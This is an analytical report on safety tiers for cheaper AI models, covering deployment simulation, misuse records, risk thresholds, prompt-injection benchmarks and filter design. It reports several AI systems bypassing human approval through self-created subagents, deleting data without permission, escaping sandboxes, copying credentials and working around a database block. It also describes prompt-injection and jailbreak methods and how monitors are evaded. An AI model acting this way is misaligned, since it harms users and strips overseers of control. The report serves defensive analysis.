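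### Simulating a release with old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for forecasting how often a new model's replies will have problems. The method takes a random sample of conversations with a model already in use and cuts each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model checks that reply for problems such as harassment or lying about tool use. The share of replies with a problem is the forecast.

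The researchers compared forecasts with what happened after several GPT-5 releases, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For kinds of prohibited content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation predicted exact rates less accurately. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall, and the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

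OpenAI used this method before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. That would be 860 violations a day at 10 million daily turns, and 86,000 at a billion. The estimate covers what the model writes before any filtering, so filters could reduce the number users see.

OpenAI ran the simulation only for Sol, and nothing comparable exists for Terra or Luna. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate, even roughly, how many failures Terra and Luna produce by multiplying each model's failure rate by its traffic. Other tests don't suggest that the smaller models are much worse. On prompts about severe biological threats, Sol avoided unsafe answers 94.3% of the time, Terra 95.0% and Luna 94.6%. But Williams and colleagues showed that tests with difficult prompts are a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

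Luna is cheaper to run than Sol, so the simulation should cost less, but finding the right conversations would be harder. Williams and colleagues left out conversations from business accounts, from OpenAI's coding tool Codex and from the API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. Much of a cheap model's use may come through such products, where people use it differently than they do in ChatGPT. To forecast Luna's failures, OpenAI would need a sample of that traffic and permission to use it.

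Outside researchers could do part of this work. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to reveal a large difference between Sol and Luna, if there is one.

The simulation is much less useful for rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it, but a billion conversations after release would produce about 100 cases. The method also relies on the people who already use a model, so it cannot show how many criminals a lower price will attract.

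### Which models attackers have used

Records of real misuse show which models some criminals choose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. The people behind these operations used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, nobody used Fable or the even more restricted Mythos.

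This is good evidence that criminals can do serious damage without a developer's strongest model, but weaker evidence that they prefer cheap ones. Anthropic does not say how many cases involved Haiku, and Opus was its most capable class of model for part of the period. Criminals have also had less time to misuse Fable and Mythos, which are newer. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce the harmful cyber tasks these newer models can perform. If those safeguards are driving attackers to Opus and Sonnet, that is a reason to strengthen protections on the less capable models.

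Some of the attacks closely fit the term "spray and pray". One person, whom Anthropic suspects of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In another operation, a suspected affiliate of the group collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

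But attackers do not always pay the listed price. One attacker spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim, so someone else paid for the tokens. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes criminals who get anonymous access to premium models by abusing free trials and registering accounts automatically. Attackers who avoid paying gain little from a cheap model, and they can use the strongest model that will do what they ask.

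A small model can be better for some jobs. Google found that PROMPTSPY, a malicious program that takes control of Android phones, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the company's cheapest models. The program sends the model a description of the phone's screen, and the model returns instructions for where to tap or swipe. The program repeats this easy task many times, so speed and price probably matter more than intelligence. A test of whether Flash-Lite could discover new software flaws would not have detected this danger. Google had described an earlier program, PROMPTFLUX, that queried another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, for new code to help it evade antivirus software. PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not yet break into a device.

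Attackers can also combine strong and weak tools. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw, which it believes they found with the help of an AI model other than Gemini. They would have needed a capable model only once, to find the flaw, and could then have exploited it against many victims with much simpler software.

Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that the most dangerous users differed from the rest in how they orchestrated their attacks rather than in technical skill. A developer that looks only at what each model can do alone will overlook this difference.

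All this evidence comes from misuse that the companies noticed, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. A thousand small frauds written with Haiku would be less likely to appear in such a report than one major attack planned with Opus, so the published cases probably understate high-volume misuse of cheap models.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

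Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from examples like phishing that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model, rather than on the model itself. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Engineers in other fields have long assessed safety this way, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. A safety assessment of a self-driving car, for example, covers the roads, speed limits and weather the car will encounter. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly criticizes developers' frameworks for setting out what a developer must do as a model's ability rises but saying little about who may have access to that ability.

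Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses outside the model rather than rely on stronger filters for popular models. They recommend email scanners, lists of malicious websites and investigations of suspicious accounts. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while a filter has to classify each request with much less information. Their advice suits high-volume crime, because repeated activity gives investigators more evidence. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where one success could be a catastrophe and an investigation might come too late.

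A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This position is more useful to a developer with several models. The developer can train a capable model to refuse specialist help that few other sources provide, and rely more on account monitoring to catch frauds that any model could assist.

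Another proposal is to limit the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. One such threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. This kind of limit applies directly to what society cares about, and can account for the number of users as well as the model's ability. But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, because there is little data from past incidents and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce low estimates.

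Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They warn that companies tend to ask whether an ability could cause great harm without asking how likely it is to do so, which can make thresholds too strict. Ignoring likelihood could also make thresholds too lenient for a cheap, popular model.

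The company can account for exposure when it sets the capability threshold. Suppose it will accept an expected 0.01 serious harms a year from one kind of misuse, and expects 100 attempts a year, 10% of which will get past the safeguards. The model's help can then be decisive in no more than 0.1% of the attempts that get through. If a lower price brings 1,000 attempts, the limit falls to 0.01%. The company would have to accept a less capable model or improve its safeguards so that only 1% of attempts got through.

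The unit used for a risk limit also matters. Koessler and colleagues note that aviation sets its limits per flight-hour. A similar limit per conversation would allow total harm to grow with use, while a yearly limit on a model's total harm would become stricter as use grew. For example, a limit of 100 harms a year allows one harm per 100,000 conversations if there are 10 million conversations that year, but only one per 10 million if there are a billion.

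A developer might object that it can test a model's ability before release but cannot know how people will use the model until afterward. Koessler and colleagues agree that ability is easier to evaluate than risk. The objection is strongest for estimates of the number of attackers, because governments know more than companies about who wants to cause harm and what resources those people have.

It is weaker for ordinary use. The developer sets the price, decides which customers get access and usually has records from an earlier model. When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, it had a year of experience with Haiku 4.5. The tenfold price cut made those records a less reliable guide, but Anthropic could use them without an exact forecast. A developer in that position can calculate the expected harm at the old level of traffic, ten times that level and a hundred times that level. If the planned safeguards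 are adequate even at a hundred times, the uncertainty about exposure does not affect the decision. If they become inadequate at ten times, the developer knows before release how much growth they can handle.

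## Protecting a cheap model that works as an agent

An agent can do harm that its user didn't ask for. If someone asks an agent to summarize the day's email and one message contains hidden instructions, the agent may follow them and forward private files to the attacker. It may also delete the wrong folder with no attacker involved. Refusal training does little to prevent either outcome because the user's request was harmless, unlike a criminal's request for a phishing email.

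The damage from prompt injection depends largely on the agent's permissions. Anthropic considers it especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for its user, because an attacker can then steal the data or trigger actions the user never approved. Forwarding a file takes no special skill, so a small model can do it as well as a flagship model can.

A single web page with hidden instructions can compromise any agent that reads it, even if the attacker doesn't know whose agent it is. The risk from this kind of attack, called prompt injection, therefore grows with ordinary use, unlike the risk from most kinds of misuse.

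### A strong model directing many cheap ones

Anthropic promotes Haiku 5.5 as a subagent, an agent that works for another agent, such as one running on Opus 5.5. On a research task, the directing agent might have twenty Haiku agents each read a website and report back in a paragraph. The cheap models would read nearly all the outside material, including anything an attacker had planted in it.

This arrangement can make the whole system safer. If the subagents can only read pages and write reports, a hijacked one can return a false report but cannot send an email or delete a file. The directing model can do both, but it never receives the hostile page.

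But a false report can also do damage. The directing model may give its subagent's report more weight than a stranger's website. If the report recommends installing a program, the directing model might install it. And if every subagent has the same permissions as the directing model, an attacker only has to compromise the weakest model to use those permissions.

Agents also can't reliably approve one another's work. In tests of Sonnet 5, Anthropic noticed that the model tended to get around human approval, for example by creating subagents to approve what it had done. It also sometimes deleted information after being told to ask first. This behavior was rare overall, but slightly more common than in Anthropic's more capable models. Software that asks for approval therefore has to check that the answer comes from a person.

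### Prompt injection by tier

The best public comparison uses a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government testers and several AI developers. People competed in 28 scenarios to trick agents into harmful acts that are hard to undo, such as leaking private data or sending money. The benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks that worked well across different models. It measures how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in a given number of attempts.

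Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. The rate for Haiku 5.5 is about seven times the rate for Opus 5.5, but the drop from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 was larger than the remaining gap.

Haiku 5.5's result also varies greatly with the type of work. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time in coding, 4.0% when the model used other software tools, and 24.4% when it operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic promotes Haiku 5.5 for browser use. A customer whose browser agent works from screenshots should probably give more weight to the 24.4% than to the overall 7.1%.

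Large models have the same weakness. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%.

Haiku 5.5 did much better on a second test, which used an automated attacker from Gray Swan. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, a similar rate to that for Anthropic's strongest models. Against Haiku 4.5, 58% of attempts succeeded in coding and 19% in computer use.

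That result is encouraging, but Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models. A new model might resist its attacks because they are out of date, and an attacker who practiced on Haiku 5.5 could do better. Attackers also have a strong reason to practice on a cheap model with many users.

Size did not determine how well models resisted attacks in Anthropic's browser tests either. Professional testers made ten attempts to attack agents in each of 129 simulated environments. Without extra safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against the mid-priced Sonnet 5, 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's browser safeguards, which are outside the model, reduced the rates to 0% for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 and 0.08% for Opus 4.8, almost eliminating the difference between models.

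### OpenAI's three tiers

Anthropic also ran the Gray Swan benchmark on the GPT-5.6 family, and OpenAI published its own tests of how the three models behave as agents. Lower is better in the first row of the table, which comes from Anthropic, and higher is better in the rest, which come from OpenAI.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
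| Resists attacks through links to outside services | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Resists attacks in search and tool calls | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% |
| Avoids overwriting the user's data | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Avoids overwriting data and completes the task | 44% | 37% | 32% |
| Asks before a financial transaction | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Asks before a high-stakes message | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Asks before other risky actions | 93% | 94% | 93% |

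When Anthropic ran the Gray Swan benchmark, Luna was more than twice as vulnerable as Sol. In OpenAI's prompt injection tests, the two models were almost equal, and Terra did best in search and tool calls. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and it tested the models through OpenAI's public service, with whatever protections that included. Its results are still more useful for comparing tiers, because OpenAI used known attacks, and a test can't rank models that all score at least 99.9%. The Gray Swan benchmark also includes work through a screen, where agents are often weakest.

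In August, OpenAI added another test using GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns by competing against other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that few attacks succeeded directly in a chat, but more succeeded through tools and outside content. A model that resists most attacks in a chat can therefore still be risky as an agent.

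### Which protections weaken in a smaller model

Luna is worse than Sol at avoiding accidents. OpenAI tested whether each model, working as an agent, preserved a user's own changes when they were in the way of its task. Luna failed 27% of the time and Sol 17%. OpenAI designed the test to be difficult, so customers would not see these same failure rates. Still, accidents can happen without an attacker, in any run where the agent can overwrite something. If Luna did ten times as many such runs as Sol, and both failed at the test's rates, Luna would cause about sixteen times as many accidents.

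Luna asks for confirmation as reliably as Sol, probably because asking before a payment means recognizing a familiar situation and following a rule. Protecting a user's edits through a long task means keeping track of many details, which a small model can fail to do even if it has learned the rule.

Refusing harmful tasks doesn't seem to require a large model either. Anthropic gave its models 61 prohibited cyber requests, such as writing malware, ten times each. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% and Opus 5.5 81.0%. Anthropic also tested 112 harmful tasks on a simulated computer, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of these and Opus 5.5 79.5%. The earlier Haiku 4.5 refused only 66.6% of the cyber requests and 58.9% of the computer tasks.

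Haiku 5.5's lead over Opus 5.5 is small, equal to about two of the 61 cyber requests. Opus 5.5 is also easy to beat, because it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model evaluated in Anthropic's own tests of agents. Its predecessor, Opus 5, refused 93.75% of the computer tasks. The results suggest only that Haiku 5.5 refuses about as often as other recent Claude models. They do not cover hijacking, in which the user's request is harmless.

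A model can also behave well by itself and still be easy to hijack. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, the company called it "by this metric, our safest model yet", because it misbehaved less often in an automated test than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. A year later, the same model had the 83.2% result on the Gray Swan benchmark. The earlier test measured what the model did wrong on its own, so a good score didn't show that it would resist someone else's instructions.

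### Counting hijackings for a flagship and a cheaper model

A rough estimate of how often attackers hijack an agent is:

hijackings per week = runs per week × share of runs that meet hostile content × chance that one attack succeeds

The last term has to be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because an agent that opens one hostile page normally meets one attack. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic measured a success rate for Opus 5 of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For Sol, the two rates were 3.1% and 20.0%.

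These attempts are not independent. If they were, Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1% would give 38% within 15 attempts, almost twice the measured 20.0%. A developer therefore has to measure the single-attempt rate directly.

In the following example, the flagship has Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%. The cheaper model has 0.6%, which is a guess for a model like Haiku 5.5. The guess is based on Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 0.5% on one attempt and 5.5% within 15 attempts. Haiku's rate within 15 attempts is slightly higher, at 7.1%. The other numbers are invented.

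| | Flagship | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per week | 1 million | 20 million |
| Share that meet hostile content | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Runs that meet an attack | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Hijackings per week | 2 | 120 |

The cheaper model has sixty times as many hijackings because it is three times as vulnerable and does twenty times as many runs, so most of the difference comes from volume. Even if the developer made it as resistant as the flagship, it would have 40 hijackings a week. To match the flagship's two a week, the attack success rate would have to fall to 0.01%, one-twentieth of the flagship's rate. Using the 15-attempt rates of 2.0% and 7.1% by mistake would give 20 and 1,420 hijackings, ten to twelve times the correct figures.

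Nobody has published the number of agent runs by tier, so the ratio of twenty may be wrong for a particular developer. It is plausible for a team where one directing model uses twenty subagents. It would also be affordable, because at short-prompt prices twenty Haiku 5.5 runs cost a quarter as much as one Fable 5.2 run of the same length.

The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison because the benchmark uses attacks that had already worked on several models, and most hostile text on the web is probably cruder. How often an agent encounters an attack also depends on its job. An agent that reads strangers' emails will encounter attacks regularly, but one that sorts a company's own invoices may almost never do so.

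A count of hijackings also leaves out how much damage each one does. Suppose only one in a hundred of the cheaper agents has permission to do anything serious, while every flagship agent can move money or change important files. About 1.2 of the cheaper model's 120 hijackings would then be serious, compared with both of the flagship's. The cheaper model would be the smaller danger, even though it is more vulnerable and handles more traffic.

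### Agent incidents disclosed in 2026

The most serious incidents disclosed this year are evidence for putting the strongest protections on the most capable models. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and explained that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems.

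When the companies have named the model involved in an incident, it has been a powerful one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the restricted Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's summary of the OpenAI incident does not give the tier of the models involved.

A small model would probably have failed at the hardest of these attacks. Haiku 5.5 rarely managed to exploit even known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, so it is unlikely to find a new flaw and use it to escape a test environment.

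Other incidents required much less skill. OpenAI described two that happened while GPT-5.6 Sol was working for the company's own staff. In one, a user had allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. When Sol couldn't find them, it ran the cleanup on three others without asking, killed programs running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. In the other, a job could not read its files, so Sol searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running but had not authorized it to do this.

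A cheap model could make either mistake if it had the same access. OpenAI suspects that Sol's persistence at the highest effort settings was partly to blame. It found that Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, although the rate was still low. This persistence may be more common in flagships, which customers use for long and difficult jobs. But Sonnet 5 avoided human approval more often than stronger models did, so the evidence is mixed.

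The published incidents also come from situations where strong models are likely to be used. Companies run their hardest hacking tests on strong models, and OpenAI's staff often used Sol at its highest settings. The incidents are good evidence that greater capability makes the worst accidents worse, but we can learn little from them about how often cheap agents cause ordinary accidents.

A less capable model can still act in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of Haiku 5.5 causing catastrophic harm this way as low, the same rating it gave Sonnet 5.5. In August, it had raised its general estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

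### Controls that depend on permissions

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the research Schneier linked to was about jailbreaks, and that a model with a different design might separate trusted from untrusted text. Today's agents need protection whoever is right, because even Opus 5.5 fails occasionally. Whoever builds an agent should assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and limit the damage it can do.

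Limiting access is the most useful control for cheap agents because it works at any volume. An agent that summarizes documents doesn't need to send email, and one that answers customers' questions doesn't need every customer's records. The builder should be especially careful about giving one agent all three of private data, untrusted material and a way to send information out. In a team of agents, each subagent should get only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts.

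Confirmation before risky actions works best when the surrounding software enforces it. Luna asks for confirmation as reliably as Sol, but both missed about 7% of the cases in OpenAI's general test. A payment system, for example, can hold each transfer until a person approves it, even if the model fails to ask.

People can check only a limited number of approval requests. If a company runs a million agent tasks a week and 1% need approval, its staff will get 10,000 requests. At ten seconds each, reviewing them takes about 28 hours, and people who approve thousands of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. The company should require confirmation only for actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and block any other actions the agent doesn't need.

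Even a firm block can fail if the agent finds a way around it. Anthropic described a task in which Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a company's live database and a policy stopped it. The model considered asking the user to do it, then used a workaround instead. Readings of its internal activity suggested that it falsely believed the user had already approved the deletion. The rule is safest in the database, where the agent's account should not be able to delete those rows by any route.

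Filters can catch some attacks before they get that far. In many of its products, Anthropic uses classifiers called probes to check what an agent reads for hidden instructions before the agent acts on it. Some products also have a mode in which another classifier blocks dangerous actions, so an attack must get past both. In a coding test with an automated attacker, the probes alone cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. A similar reduction would lower the 120 weekly hijackings in the example to about 40. Customers who build their own agents need to find out whether these filters are included or they must supply their own.

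Isolation means running an agent in a separate environment, such as a temporary virtual machine, with no connection to systems it doesn't need. A mistake then destroys a copy instead of the original. In the Hugging Face incident, a very capable model broke out of such an environment, so isolation may be more dependable for a small model. But it has to be set up correctly for any model. In Anthropic's incidents, a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet.

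Logging can help a company undo the damage from an attack and find other victims, though it cannot stop an action. The log should record what each agent read, which tools it used and who approved its actions, and the agents should not be able to edit it. When several agents work together, the log also has to record which model took each step. If a Haiku agent read a hostile page and an Opus agent then deleted the files, investigators who had a record of only the deletion would focus on the wrong model.

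## Choosing which safeguards to keep, lighten or drop

A model's developer decides which protections to run for every customer, while permissions, isolation and logs are mostly up to whoever builds an agent with the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept most of their protections on their cheaper models and left out one or two, so a model with "lighter" safeguards can still have several filters.

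### What GPT-5.6 Luna has and lacks

OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High and gave them most of the same protections. It trained each one to refuse dangerous requests. In biology, it kept this training separate from the training of its filters so that the models and the filters would be less likely to fail on the same requests.

A two-stage monitor then scans every conversation. First, a fast classifier checks whether it is about one of the dangerous fields. Anything flagged goes to the second stage, a language model called a safety reasoner, which classifies the threat an answer poses and blocks the answer if the risk is high. Accounts that repeatedly set off the monitor can face a review, stricter filtering or a ban.

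Only Sol and Terra have activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal activity. When these flag a possibly harmful answer, the system pauses it while a separate check determines whether to block it. The activation classifiers are also part of the monitor's first stage, where a flag from any classifier sends the conversation to the safety reasoner. Luna has only the ordinary text classifier at that stage, so a dangerous request that it misses never reaches the safety reasoner.

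Suppose the text classifier misses 10% of dangerous conversations and the activation classifier misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2% get past both, so Luna's first stage would miss five times as many as Sol's. The real difference is probably smaller, since both classifiers may miss a well-disguised request.

On a deliberately hard set of examples, the monitor caught 94.8% of dangerous cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI published one figure for each field rather than one for each model, so the results don't show how much protection Luna loses without activation classifiers. That comparison would be the best evidence for or against leaving them out.

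The monitor missed 19.4% of the cybersecurity cases, nearly four times the share it missed in biology. More misses may be tolerable in cybersecurity because, as OpenAI points out, serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. If each dangerous exchange had an independent 19.4% chance of getting through, three in a row would all get through only 0.7% of the time.

A universal jailbreak removes that advantage, because the same trick works every time. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

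OpenAI's search for jailbreaks shows how much the filters contribute. With blocking switched off, an attacker using the best jailbreak OpenAI found could solve 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking problems. Sol's ordinary score was 83.6%, so the jailbreak got past the model's refusals with almost no loss of ability. With blocking on, the attacker solved 10%, and none after OpenAI strengthened its defenses against that attack.

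OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar result for biology. When automated attackers wrote the prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the most severe requests. OpenAI had designed those prompts to defeat its earlier models, so they are close to a worst case. Even so, a developer should not remove the monitor from a model at this level and rely on refusals.

OpenAI says the three models differ because it matched the safeguards to each model's abilities, and Luna is the weakest at hacking. Cost may be another reason, since OpenAI has to train and tune activation classifiers separately for each model, while one text classifier can serve the whole family.

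The number of users does not seem to have affected the choice. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, its model for quick answers, with new versions of Sol and Luna. This probably gave Luna many more users, but OpenAI kept the safeguards from July.

### When the cheaper model reaches Critical

In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. Only GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical in cybersecurity, also got misalignment monitoring, which checks whether the model itself is doing something it shouldn't when customers use it with tools.

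The three models differed widely in ability. On recently disclosed software flaws, Astra produced a working exploit in up to 31.5% of cases, Sol in 5.5% and Luna in none. In another test, the models could find a message board apparently used by other agents. Sol went on to take an unauthorized action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while Astra and Luna never did. A misalignment monitor would therefore have caught more on Sol than on Astra in this test, even though Astra was better at producing exploits.

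The gap in safeguards lasted eight weeks. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra both reached Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI applied "our strongest safeguards yet" to both, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI also changed when the models refuse high-risk requests, because tests had shown they were becoming easier to jailbreak. Sol's new rating presumably brings it under misalignment monitoring too.

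The two models still differ in one rating, since only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. That difference gives OpenAI a reason to control its staff's use of Astra more tightly and guard the model's parameters more closely, but it hardly justifies filtering customers' requests to Sol less strictly.

GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the company's "go-to model for everyday work". Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that both models went to the same groups of ChatGPT users on the same day. An exposure-based approach would also have given Sol strong protection, but OpenAI's framework did so only once the model had become dangerous enough.

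### Anthropic's sets of safeguards

The safeguards on Anthropic's current models differ mainly in their biology filters. Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the earlier Opus 5 have one set of protections against chemical and biological weapons. Opus 5.5 has a broader set that also limits dual-use research, meaning biology that could serve either medicine or weapons.

| Model | Filters | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
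| Haiku 5.5 | Block help with known weapons, as on Opus 5 | Anyone |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Block help with known weapons, as on Opus 5 | Anyone |
| Opus 5.5 | Block help with weapons and limit dual-use biology | Anyone |
| Fable 5 | Classifiers decline some requests, which go to Opus 4.8 | Anyone |
| Mythos 5 | None of the classifiers that decline requests on Fable 5 | Selected users |

OpenAI handles dual-use biology differently than Anthropic does. Its monitor covers all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, and restricts help such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. The two companies may define dual-use research differently, but a biologist looking for a cheap model with fewer restrictions would probably do better with one of Anthropic's models.

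Sonnet 5.5 shares Haiku 5.5's biology filters, but it needs cyber protections more like those of Opus 5.5 because it performed closer to Opus than to Haiku in multi-stage hacking tests. A developer that chose one overall level of protection for each model would give Sonnet too much in biology or too little in cybersecurity.

The models' own refusals vary much less. Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2% of prohibited cyber requests and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%, close to the rates for Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted security requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. Better training made the small model both stricter with harmful requests and more useful for legitimate ones, so Anthropic did not have to trade one for the other in the model's own behavior.

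### The case of Sonnet 5.5

Sonnet 5.5 scores only about one point below Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's combined index and did almost as well on the tests for known weapons. Yet Sonnet has narrower biology safeguards and costs half as much.

Anthropic's reason is that Sonnet is less able to develop new weapons, which the company links to the model's trouble with long, open-ended research. Sonnet also has the protections that Anthropic's thresholds call for. Sonnet and Opus 5.5 both count as CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, and neither reaches CB-2, the threshold for new ones. The limits on dual-use research in Opus 5.5 therefore look like a precaution Anthropic took before its thresholds required it. Anthropic had to decide whether to extend that precaution to Sonnet, a cheaper model.

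Anthropic's published summaries are hard to reconcile on how capable Sonnet 5.5 is of developing new weapons. In the Sonnet 5.5 summary, Anthropic estimates that the model is similar to or below Opus 5. In the Haiku 5.5 summary, it places Haiku "below" Opus 5 but "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet is ahead of Opus 5. Both statements could be true if Anthropic chose its words loosely or gave weight to different tests.

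The ranking matters because Sonnet 5.5 has the same safeguards as Opus 5. If Sonnet 5.5 is no better than Opus 5 at developing new weapons, using the same safeguards is consistent. If its ability falls between that of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic needs a reason to group it with the weaker model, Opus 5.

A malicious biologist blocked by the filters on Opus 5.5 could turn to Sonnet. Sonnet has trouble managing a long project, but the biologist could do that and ask Sonnet for help with one step at a time. Anthropic could answer that anyone able to do this already has the rare judgment that CB-2 is about, so Sonnet's help would add little. That argument is less convincing for a team with an experienced leader and gaps in its technical knowledge.

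The number of Sonnet users matters little for such a rare kind of misuse, so leaving the limits off is reasonable if Sonnet really is much worse at long research projects.

Anthropic could also make the decision depend less on that judgment. If an account repeatedly ran into the dual-use limits on Opus 5.5, the company could apply the same limits to that account on Sonnet and leave Sonnet open to other biologists. OpenAI can already move suspicious accounts to stricter filtering, and it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high risk.

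### Fallback to a weaker model

When a filter blocks a request on one model, the user can often send it to another. Anthropic automated this for Fable 5, which passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. OpenAI lets people using GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT and Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model.

When the flagship's filter blocks a harmless request, an older model can often answer it well enough. But the flagship's safety then depends partly on the older model's protections.

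Suppose a flagship model gets a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 1,000 harmless ones. The fallback model receives all 1,095, and 8.7% of them are dangerous, compared with 0.01% of the original traffic. If the fallback model's own safeguards stop 90% of the dangerous requests it receives, it answers about ten, while the flagship answers at most the five its filter missed.

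Ten answers from the weaker model could still do less harm than five from the stronger one. This seems likely in biology if the weaker model lacks the necessary skill. It is less likely for simple malware, which both models may be able to write.

A determined attacker gains little from automatic fallback, because anyone blocked on Fable 5 could have opened Opus 4.8 directly. This is a reason to protect Opus 4.8 well whether or not it serves as a fallback. But with automatic fallback, the developer knows that a filter has just flagged the request, so it can apply a stricter filter on the second model and count the request against the user's account. If the second model could give the same dangerous help, the developer should refuse the request instead of passing it on.

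Fallback also limits which protections the developer can drop later. If Anthropic loosened the filters on Opus 4.8 because newer models had overtaken it, blocked requests that fall back from Fable 5 would go through weaker filters too. Similarly, if a user retried a blocked Sol prompt on Luna, the only GPT-5.6 model without activation classifiers, the text classifier would have to catch a request that only Sol's activation classifiers might have flagged.

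### Computing cost and delay

A text classifier costs the same to run on a given amount of text, whichever model wrote it. Screening therefore adds a larger percentage to the price of a cheaper model. The table uses a hypothetical screening cost of 10 cents per million output tokens.

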